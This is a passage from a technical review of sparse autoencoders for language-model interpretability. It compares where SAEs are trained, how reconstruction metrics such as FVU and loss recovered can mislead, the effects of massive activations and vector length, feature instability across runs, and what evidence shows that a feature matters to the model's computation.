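| Attention output after $W_O$ | 0.6–0.9 | 0.001–0.01 |
| MLP output | 0.5–0.9 | 0.02–0.2 |
| Transcoder (predicting the MLP output) | 0.4–0.9 | 0.02–0.3 |

He and colleagues write that residual stream SAEs generally do best on sparsity, explained variance and loss. But in their own plots for Llama, the loss rises least when an SAE replaces an attention output and most when it replaces the residual stream, as in Gemma.

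The explained variance figures from He and colleagues can't be compared directly with Gemma's, because He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean first. If the mean has a squared length of 4, the variance around it is 1 and the squared error is 0.25, their formula gives 95%, whereas an FVU of 0.25 corresponds to 75%. A site with a large constant part therefore scores better even if the variation around the mean is reconstructed no better.

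### Why equal scores can mean different things

The loss increase can be larger for the residual stream even if its SAEs are no worse, because a sublayer's output is usually only a small part of the stream. Suppose the output has a tenth of the stream's length, and an SAE misses a fifth of the output's squared length. The error is then 0.2% of the stream's squared length. An SAE that misses a fifth of the stream's own squared length makes an error of 20%, which is a hundred times as large. Lieberum and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and add that every later layer depends on the stream for what earlier layers have computed.

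Loss recovered is meant to correct for this, but it depends heavily on how much zeroing the site raises the loss. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.05 scores 80% where zeroing raises it by 0.25, and 99.4% where zeroing raises it by 8. At the second site, a score of 80% would mean a loss increase of 1.6, which multiplies the model's perplexity by about five.

Neither measure is right for every purpose. The plain increase in loss shows how much the replacement harms the model, but it makes SAEs look good at sites that matter little on their own. Llama's attention SAEs look excellent with an increase of 0.005. If zeroing the layer increased the loss by 0.03, as in the Gemma-7B example near the start, the loss recovered would be only 83%. He and colleagues don't report the increase from zeroing, so the real figure can't be calculated. A useful report of an SAE would give the increases in loss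 from both replacement and zeroing, along with L0 and FVU.

Sites also differ in effective rank. Attention outputs vary in fewer directions than the residual stream, so the same number of active features might reconstruct them more completely even if the features were no better.

The normalised vector before an MLP is a copy that goes only to that MLP, while the original stays in the residual stream. Replacing the copy with an SAE's reconstruction directly affects one sublayer, whereas replacing the residual stream vector affects every later layer. The loss should therefore increase less at the normalisation output, even if the two reconstructions are equally accurate.

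### The polysemous-word test

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, compared sites by how well their features distinguish a word's meanings. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half the pairs the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and in the other half it has different meanings, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth. For each sentence they recorded which feature was most active at the word. Ideally, the two sentences have the same top feature if the word's meaning is the same, and different ones if it isn't.

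SAEs with 24,576 features were trained on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small. The attention SAE had the highest specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. It also had the lowest F1 score, which combines how often same-meaning pairs share a top feature with how often a shared top feature indicates the same meaning.

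Minegishi and colleagues take the high specificity as a sign that attention helps to distinguish word meanings. That may be true, but the combination with a low F1 score suggests a less flattering reading. Imagine 100 pairs of each kind:

| | Same top feature, same meaning | Same top feature, different meaning | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.60 |
| SAE B | 20 | 15 | 85% | 0.30 |

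SAE B has much higher specificity than SAE A, but it sorts only 105 of the 200 pairs correctly, compared with 120 for SAE A. Its top feature changes more often, whether or not the meaning does. Minegishi and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE that activates features at random gets almost perfect specificity because two random choices hardly ever coincide.

Attention outputs are a likely place for this to happen. They carry information from the surrounding words, which differ between any two sentences, so the top feature may reflect the context rather than the word's meaning. All three SAEs also used the same L1 coefficient, which doesn't produce equal sparsity unless the activations have the same scale, so unequal sparsity could explain part of the difference. The comparison includes no normalisation output, and I would not extend it to one, since a normalisation output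 is closer to the residual stream than to the attention output.

### Where transcoders fit in

Transcoders are the most common sparse models that read a normalisation output. Lieberum and colleagues moved the RMSNorm gain into the MLP's input matrices before training their transcoders on Gemma 2 2B. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but the encoder then reads vectors that all have the same norm.

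At equal L0, these transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP output did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons for the discrepancy: transcoders may work less well with larger models or with Gemma's gated MLPs, JumpReLU may help SAEs more, the training methods differed, or one of the two studies may contain a mistake. They didn't test these explanations. In Llama Scope, the loss increases for transcoders and MLP-output SAEs are of similar size.

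Transcoder results don't settle how well sparse features can describe the normalised vector, because a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output, not to reconstruct its input. If an MLP responds to only one of 100 equally variable directions in its input, a transcoder could predict the output perfectly with features that capture 1% of the input's variance. A transcoder can also predict the output poorly when the input is easy to describe, if the MLP combines the input in a way that a single layer of features can't reproduce.

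Some transcoders have a skip connection, a learned linear map from input to output that bypasses the features. McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers FVU at a given L0, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends it for tracing computations. The skip connection also makes comparisons with SAEs harder, because L0 doesn't count the part of the prediction that passes through the linear map.

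### Which differences come from normalisation itself?

One difference follows directly from the mathematics. Squared error gives long vectors more weight, and normalisation takes most of that extra weight away. Take two tokens whose vectors have lengths 10 and 1, and let an SAE reconstruct them with errors of length 1 and 0.5. If the average activation is zero, the raw FVU is

$$\frac{1^2 + 0.5^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.2\%.$$

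Dividing each vector and its error by the vector's length gives

$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.5^2}{1^2 + 1^2} = 13\%.$$

The SAE's poor reconstruction of the short vector counts fully in the second calculation, though the SAE itself is no worse. Training after normalisation penalises that error, while training on the raw stream barely does. A higher FVU after normalisation would therefore not show that normalised vectors are harder to describe.

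Length can also affect which features an SAE learns. A feature's score is a dot product, so a longer vector raises it even if the direction stays the same. According to *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), ordinary SAEs on the residual stream use features to represent this length, although the next RMSNorm discards it. On tokens with long vectors, these features fill most of the active-feature slots and leave few to represent direction. The paper compares these SAEs with ones that score features by direction alone. Both kinds reconstruct equally well, have at least 99% of their features alive and get similar interpretability ratings, but their results differ by 14.6% on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict known properties of the input.

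This is the best indication so far that removing the length of activation vectors would change the features, and that the change could fail to show up in reconstruction scores. It is indirect because the paper changes how the SAE scores features, rather than the site it is trained on, and because a real normalisation layer also applies a gain.

The differences between sites in Gemma 2 are much harder to attribute. Normalisation affects even the attention SAEs, because their errors pass through $W_O$ and the closing RMSNorm before they reach the residual stream. If an attention SAE returns every vector 10% too short, the RMSNorm restores the length and the model's loss hardly changes. An MLP SAE sits after the RMSNorm, so the same error reaches the stream uncorrected. Part of any gap in loss between these two sites could therefore come from where the SAE sits relative to the RMSNorm.

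A fairly simple direct test would be to train two SAEs with the same L0 and dictionary size, one just before a normalisation layer and one just after it. One could pass the first SAE's reconstructions through the layer, then measure FVU for both SAEs on the normalised vectors. One could also feed each SAE's reconstructions only to the next sublayer, leaving the residual stream intact. Any remaining difference would come from which side of the layer each SAE was trained on, not from the measure or from how many later layers the error reaches.

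## When does a reconstruction score mislead?

FVU averages squared errors over all directions and tokens, so one direction or a small group of tokens can determine most of the result. An SAE can therefore score almost perfectly and still miss a third of the variation in the rest of the data. An SAE can also score badly even though the model makes nearly the same predictions with the SAE's output as with the real activations. Most experiments on these problems used the residual stream, but some of the causes also matter for attention and normalisation outputs.

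### One direction with most of the variance

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. Early MLPs write these values into the residual stream, where they cause the tokens to attract attention whatever their content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how massive activations affect SAEs by training TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on the middle-layer residual stream of ten language models. A single direction held most of the variance in these models, from about 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

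Let $w$ be that direction's share of the variance. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so FVU is a weighted average of the error along the dominant direction and the error everywhere else:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes the first term close to zero. This leaves

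$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}.$$

In GPT-2 Small, $w$ is 0.9685 and the SAE leaves 0.44% of the variance unexplained. Dividing 0.0044 by 0.0315 gives 0.14, so an SAE that explains 99.6% of the variance misses about 14% of the variance outside one direction. Delisle and Tan checked the rule in nine models, and it matched the measured errors to within 0.2% in all of them. The table shows five of these models.

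| Model | Share of the dominant direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |

The Qwen SAE is less accurate than the Gemma SAE outside the dominant direction, even though its overall score makes it look about 180 times as accurate.

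The direction dominates because of very few tokens. In GPT-2 Small, only 1.4% of tokens have unusually long vectors. Leaving out the first position of each text reduces the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B. The score therefore depends heavily on which tokens researchers include.

An SAE's reconstruction score can improve when the test data includes vectors that it reconstructs badly. This happened with one of the SAEs for Qwen3-8B in Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs for Qwen models. Its developers had removed extremely long vectors from the training data. When Delisle and Tan also removed the longest 0.8% of vectors from the test data, the SAE had an FVU of 0.33. With those vectors included, its FVU fell to 0.23, although its error outside the dominant direction was now 21 times the variance there. The FVU fell because the long vectors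 added so much variance.

The residual stream scores in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are mostly sound in this respect. When Delisle and Tan left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2% to 5% higher than the overall figure. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice as high.

### Why the most important features change between runs

Delisle and Tan also ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's loss rises when each one is removed, then looked for the same features in SAEs trained from other random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2 Small, only 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred, compared with 47% of all live features, and results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B and three Pythia models. Some features change between runs in any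 SAE, but one would expect the most important ones to be the most stable.

Massive activations can cause this. Suppose the dominant part of a token's vector is (100, 0, 0). A feature along (1, 0, 0) with the value 100 reproduces it. So do two features along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with the value 83.3, because their sideways parts cancel. Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with the first pair. A TopK SAE's training loss is the same for all of these solutions as long as it has enough active features to spare.

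Removing one feature of the first pair leaves (50, −66.7, 0) or its mirror image. This vector has lost half of the dominant part and gained a large sideways component that the model never produced. To find out which change raises the loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88% to 100% of the loss increase from removing the whole feature. These features therefore rank high mainly because removing them breaks a cancellation inside the SAE, so their rank is weak evidence of their role in the model.

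An L1 penalty discourages such pairs, because the two values add up to 167 while the single aligned feature has a value of only 100. Adding a small penalty to the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. In ordinary ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, at least 95% of the top 50 recurred in every model tested. Newer designs dropped this penalty because it shrinks feature values, but the penalty also appears to have prevented this instability.

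### Bypassing the dominant direction

The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose is to keep the dominant direction away from the SAE. If $\mu$ is the average activation and $v$ is the dominant direction with length one, the SAE receives only the remainder $r$, and the removed part goes back in afterwards:

$$r = (x-\mu) - \big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v, \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + \mathrm{SAE}(r) + \big(v\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v$$

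With this bypass, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the models that had shown the problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of the remaining variance that the SAE missed fell from 33% to 22%, and the loss increase from 0.115 to 0.065. Elsewhere, the error outside the dominant direction fell by only 1% to 5%. The bypass passes along one extra number per token, but this accounts for only part of the gain. When Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active features to 63 to compensate, the SAEs for the four models they tested kept 68% to 99% of the improvement.

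The bypass probably helps because it frees active features to represent the rest of the vector. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions that overlap noticeably with the dominant direction, leaving almost none for anything else.

For an existing SAE, leaving such features out of the ranking is enough. Between 78% and 96% of the new top 50 then recurred. Neither remedy explains the dominant component, which the bypass only copies. Replacing that component with its average in Qwen2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4, so the model depends on it. The bypass changed sparse probing accuracy with 20 features by less than one percentage point on average.

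### Features that respond to a vector's length

Long vectors can also affect which features an SAE learns, because an ordinary encoder's dot product grows with a vector's length, which the next sublayer ignores. *Size Doesn't Matter*, by Naihin and Stambler, describes an SAE whose encoder can ignore most of it too:

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_i$$

Here $x_c$ is the activation minus the decoder's bias, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the feature's encoder direction and bias. The exponent $a$ controls how much length affects the score. With $a = 1$ the score is a dot product, up to a constant factor, and with $a = 0$ only direction matters.

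Suppose one feature has a cosine of 0.2 with a vector of length 60, and another has a cosine of 0.9 with a vector of length 10. Leaving out the constants, their dot products are 12 and 9, so the poorly aligned feature scores higher. If length is instead raised to the power $a = 0.26$, the scores are 0.58 and 1.64, and the well-aligned feature scores higher. These SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so scoring by dot product can leave fewer active features for short vectors.

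The encoder can't discard length completely, because the decoder has to reconstruct the vector at its original length. In an early test with plain cosines and no learned scale, 97% of the features died. Naihin and Stambler therefore made the exponent on length a learned parameter. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a single exponent shared by all features settled at 0.26. With a separate exponent for each feature, the average was 0.08 and none was above 0.5.

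The SAE with separate exponents explained 77.1% of the variance and the standard one 77.0%. But average sparse-probing accuracy across eight classification tasks, using the single best feature, rose from 0.667 to 0.813. In one run, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.99 for identifying a text's language and from 0.52 to 0.81 for programming languages, but only from 0.71 to 0.74 for news topics. It fell from 0.92 to 0.88 for the sentiment of product reviews, perhaps because length carries useful information for that task.

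Another of Naihin and Stambler's experiments suggests that part of the gain comes from better feature selection, although they attribute it mostly to features the standard SAE never learns. They took a standard SAE trained on fewer tokens and changed only how it scores features, without retraining it. Its probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as for an SAE trained with the cosine score (0.766). Much of the useful information was evidently already in the dictionary, but the dot product selected the wrong features. The change also lowered the explained variance from 71% to 60%, so it isn't a substitute for training with the cosine score.

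The advantage was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 percentage points, and disappeared in the deep layers of three models with LayerNorm. Naihin and Stambler separately tested whether cosines or dot products better predict how much removing a feature's direction changes the model's output. In Pythia-2.8B, cosines were better for nearly all features in layer 8 but for only 40% in layer 24.

Some researchers suggest that LayerNorm preserves some information about the input vector's length through the mean. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since scaling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged, as with RMSNorm. Length might still correlate with direction in those layers, but nobody has tested this.

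### A sound average with a failing quarter

The standard SAE failed mainly on long vectors. Naihin and Stambler divided the tokens into four equal groups by vector length. Both kinds of SAE reconstructed the three groups with shorter vectors about equally well. In the group with the longest vectors, the standard SAE's explained variance was −184, so its squared error was 185 times the variance within the group. The cosine-scored SAEs reached 0.25 and 0.33. A standard SAE that other researchers trained independently also failed, with an explained variance of −136.

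Naihin and Stambler attribute the good overall score to a difference in denominators. A group's score divides the error by the variance within that group, whereas the overall score divides it by the variance across all tokens. Suppose the variance is 100 across all tokens but only 1 among the longest vectors, which resemble one another. If the squared error is 20 in every group, the SAE explains 80% of the variance overall, but its score on the longest vectors is $1 - 20/1 = -19$.

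This effect is real, but it can't fully account for the reported figures. Naihin and Stambler also report that the standard SAE's reconstructions in the top group were 9.5 times as long as the originals. A reconstruction that long is off by at least 8.5 times the vector's length, so its squared error is at least 72 times the squared length. The top group contains the longest vectors, so it accounts for at least a quarter of the total squared length. If the ratio of 9.5 held throughout the group, the overall squared error would be at least 18 times the total variance, and the SAE could not explain 77% of that variance.

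The two results probably come from different samples of tokens or different ways of averaging. They are good evidence that standard SAEs can fail on long vectors, but the size of the failure is uncertain. Reporting errors by vector length, with the same tokens and denominator as the overall score, would show how large it is.

### Good predictions from poor reconstructions

A poor reconstruction score can also mislead. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve GPT-2 Small's predictions rather than to reconstruct its activations. They inserted the SAE's output into the model, ran the remaining layers, and minimised the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, plus an L1 penalty, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

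The table compares three SAEs on the residual stream before layer 6. The third also has to match the original activations in later layers.

| Training target | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the same layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

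The second SAE has 40% as many active features as the first and harms the model's performance about as little. But its squared error is much higher at layer 6 and at every later layer Braun and colleagues measured.

Part of the error arises because the SAE outputs are too short. At layers 2, 6 and 10, the outputs of the SAEs trained only on predictions had 0.67, 0.31 and 0.15 times the original length. A vector with exactly the right direction but 0.31 times the original length has a squared error of $0.69^2$, or 48%, of the original squared length. The L1 penalty encourages this shrinkage by favouring small values. The later LayerNorms largely correct the length, so the shrinkage harms the model much less than the squared error suggests.

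Length alone doesn't show how much an SAE shrinks its reconstructions, because leaving out part of a vector also makes it shorter. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an earlier version of the gated-SAE paper, separates the two by finding the single factor that would make all reconstructions as accurate as possible. The inverse of that factor is

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]},$$

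which is one for an SAE without shrinkage and lower for one that shrinks. If an SAE reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 0), the result is too short, but no rescaling would improve it, and $\gamma$ is 1. If the SAE returns (2.7, 0), $\gamma$ is 0.9. On the neurons of a one-layer model, $\gamma$ was close to one for gated SAEs. For standard SAEs it was lower, and it fell further as the L1 penalty increased.

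The SAEs trained on predictions also learned considerably different features in different runs, which scale doesn't explain. This suggests that many sets of features can produce the same predictions by different routes through the later layers, so a small increase in loss doesn't prove that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Requiring the later activations to match the original model's reduced this problem. SAEs trained this way learned similar features in different runs, and their errors in later layers were close to those of standard SAEs. Both methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard SAE training.

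### What changes at normalisation and attention outputs

Massive activations should distort the score much less after normalisation, because long vectors then lose most of their extra weight. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 64% to 6% at the final normalisation of Pythia-160M.

They also measured the effect on a GPT-2 SAE from Gao and colleagues, who trained most of their SAEs on normalised vectors because this matches how the model uses the residual stream. The SAE's error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times its overall FVU on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on the normalised activations.

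Normalising activations before training doesn't necessarily help an SAE reconstruct the original ones. When Delisle and Tan did this for Qwen2.5-7B and restored the original lengths afterwards, the SAE missed 47% of the variance outside the dominant direction, compared with 32% for a standard SAE. The model's loss with the reconstruction inserted was also 0.15 higher. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, normalising hardly changed the error. Training on normalised vectors gives no extra weight to errors on long activations, and restoring the length multiplies those errors. The result therefore concerns reconstruction of the raw residual stream, not how well the features describe what the next sublayer receives.

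Normalisation may not remove the unstable features either. A token's normalised vector can still point mostly in one direction, and pairs of features whose components perpendicular to that direction cancel can reconstruct it equally well whatever the vector's length. Researchers have not yet tested whether such pairs form at a normalisation output.

The case for cosine scoring is weaker after RMSNorm. *Size Doesn't Matter* predicts that dot-product encoders will have the same problem at any site after RMSNorm, but its experiments cover only the residual stream. RMSNorm gives all vectors the same length before it applies the gain, so at that point dot products and cosines rank tokens identically if the encoder directions have equal length and there are no biases. The gain and the SAE's bias bring back some variation, but probably far less than in the residual stream.

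Shrinkage should do more harm after normalisation than before it, because it reaches the next matrices uncorrected. End-to-end training at this site would therefore strongly push the autoencoder to preserve the vector's length, although Braun and colleagues didn't try it.

The argument about length doesn't apply to attention outputs in most models. The length of an attention output determines how much the layer changes the residual stream, so an encoder that ignored it would discard information the model uses. Only models that normalise the output before adding it to the residual stream, such as Gemma 2, discard its length.

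Attention outputs could also have a dominant direction. Their effective rank of about 60% doesn't rule this out, because that measure gives weak directions so much weight. If one direction held 90% of the variance, an SAE could leave 3% of the total variance unexplained but miss about 30% of the variance outside that direction. Reporting the largest direction's share of the variance and the FVU with that direction excluded would reveal the problem, and neither requires retraining the SAE.

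## What shows that a feature plays a part in the model's computation?

An accurate reconstruction describes an activation, but it needn't divide the activation up in the way the model does. It helps to keep four claims about a feature apart:

- It helps to reconstruct the activation.
- People can describe when it is active.
- Changing it changes the model's behaviour.
- The model itself uses it as a unit, so that later layers respond to this feature in particular and not just to others that overlap with it.

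A feature can help reconstruct a model's vectors well, be easy to describe and affect behaviour without being a unit the model uses. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates. The first is 1 in French text, the second is 1 in questions, and each is otherwise 0. One later neuron depends only on the first coordinate and makes French words more likely, while another depends only on the second and makes a question mark more likely. An SAE that can activate only one feature per token needs three features to reconstruct every vector: (0.71, 0.71) for French questions, (1, 0) for other French text and (0, 1) for questions in other languages.

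The French-question feature reconstructs its tokens perfectly, and anyone who read the texts that activate it could describe it. Removing it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the model stops predicting French words and a question mark. Yet no part of the model responds specifically to French questions. One neuron responds to language and the other to sentence type, and an SAE with two active features per token could have learned just those two directions.

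Most tests of these claims cover only the residual stream. The circuit studies described below also cover attention outputs, but none of the studies trained an SAE on a normalisation output.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Checking directly whether an SAE finds the true features requires artificial data, where those features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, matching the data.

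When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some true features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

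This proves that an SAE can get a decent reconstruction score without finding the right features, but it doesn't prove that real SAEs fail as often. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions is much more crowded than in the Llama Scope SAEs, which use about 50 active features for 4,096 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted, using residual stream activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the middle layer of Gemma, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. An SAE with decoder directions fixed at random values explained 58%, and one with a fixed random encoder explained 60%. A "soft-frozen" SAE, whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, explained 79%.

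The soft-frozen SAE came closest to ordinary SAEs on most tests, but training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 along another direction learned in training, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The SAEs with a completely fixed encoder or decoder are the stricter control, and they reconstruct clearly worse.

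### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE may also miss features the model uses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for these missing features in the reconstruction error of residual stream SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They measured how much of the error a linear map could predict from the original activation.

If an SAE has no feature for the third coordinate, its error on the activation (2, 1, 3) is (0, 0, 3). A linear map that keeps only the third coordinate predicts the SAE's error on every token. If the SAE has this feature but activates it only above a threshold, the error jumps at the threshold, so no linear map can predict it exactly. A linearly predictable error is therefore a sign of missing features, though other faults can also produce one.

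Linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a given L0. Larger dictionaries apparently add missing features without removing the unpredictable error. Large and small dictionaries also reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly. A slower, more thorough search for the best active features reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5%, but barely changed the unpredictable part.

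Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left more variance unexplained (59% compared with 54%), and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. This suggests that the unpredictable part contains fewer features of the usual kind. But both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so an explanation that uses only features leaves out something that affects the model's predictions.

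This study uses attention SAEs only to predict error. The preceding layer's reconstructed attention output, reconstructed MLP output and residual stream each predicted at most about a tenth of the total error. Nobody seems to have divided an attention SAE's own error in this way.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

If a feature's description reflects something the model has learned, a model with random weights should yield far fewer describable features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on the real models and on several random versions. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, another did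 the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model on a fresh random vector for every token, so no token had a consistent representation.

A language model wrote a description of each of 100 features per SAE, then judged, from the description alone, whether the highlighted tokens in a text were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model. Explained variance was often similar for trained and random models. Loss recovered can't be compared, because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

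Random weights can produce such features because they preserve much of the structure of the text. Like $W_O$, a random matrix turns a sum of a few directions into a sum of the same few components along new directions. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the word "cat" in a model that has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models were mostly active on one or a few distinct tokens, while features in trained models were active on a wider range of tokens in deeper layers.

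Heap and colleagues therefore accept that SAEs may find more in trained models than in untrained ones. They object to average scores because these don't show the difference, and they cite two earlier comparisons that did find one, in a one-layer language model and in models trained on chess.

The same control would be valuable for attention outputs, because Kissane and colleagues rated features by hand without comparing them with those from a random model. A random head may spread its attention over much of the text. A feature could then stay active after the word "dog" has occurred, and a reader might mistake it for a feature about pets. However, random weights are very unlikely to produce a feature that detects a specific repetition, as the "board" induction feature does.

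### Features that change from run to run

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that trained models can be distinguished from random ones by whether their features reappear when the SAE starts from different random weights. A large share of features reappeared in nearly every run on a trained GPT-2, but a far smaller share did on a random GPT-2, even though many of the random model's features still received good scores for their descriptions.

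In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but at a similar L0 they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs.

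The unstable features were rarer and contributed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing even four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. These comparisons used randomly chosen groups, so they could miss the few highly influential features that massive activations make unstable.

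The unstable features were less arbitrary as a group than they looked individually, because their directions lay mostly in a smaller part of the space that was similar across runs. Suppose one SAE learns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.33, −0.67, 0.67). No direction in one set has a cosine of 0.7 or more with any direction in the other, so no feature counts as reappearing, but both sets span the same three dimensions.

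Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to cause instability, though instability in real SAEs may have other causes too. They mention the low-dimensional outputs of attention layers as one possible source of such subspaces. SAEs trained directly on those outputs might then be especially unstable, but the study did not include any.

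Stability across runs doesn't settle whether the model uses a feature as a unit. The French-question feature would reappear in every run that allowed only one active feature per token, because that limit produces it. But an unstable feature may come from one of several equally good ways to divide up something the model does use. In that case, the whole subspace is a better candidate for the unit than any single direction in it.

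### Changing features and tracing circuits

Interventions give more direct evidence, but random features can pass these tests too. Korznikov and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark that replaces some feature values at "Paris" with those at "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts, such as the language spoken there, unchanged. Fully trained BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher L0 values. SAEs with fixed random decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62, and soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78.

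A trained mask determines which values to swap. With tens of thousands of features, an edit can work by combining many directions that mean little individually. A successful edit therefore shows that the features together give access to the information, but not that each one has a role of its own.

In circuit studies, the features also have to fit into an account of how the model reaches its answer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M's attention outputs (after $W_O$), MLP outputs and residual stream. They treated each SAE's error as part of the computation, so that the features and errors together reproduced the model exactly.

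To find the parts that matter, they compared pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". If $m$ measures the model's preference for "are" over "is", the effect of giving a feature the value it has in the second text is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\,\big(f_{\text{second}} - f_{\text{first}}\big).$$

If a feature for singular subjects falls from 2 to 0 and the derivative is −0.5, the estimated preference for "are" rises by 1. Marks and colleagues averaged the derivative over ten points between the two values, which made the estimates more accurate in early layers.

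"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested its circuits by setting everything outside them to its average value, except in the earliest layers, which were left intact. Fewer than 100 features and reconstruction errors were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half. Removing a few of the most important features eliminated the performance, even with all the errors in place, which is strong evidence that these features affect the model's behaviour.

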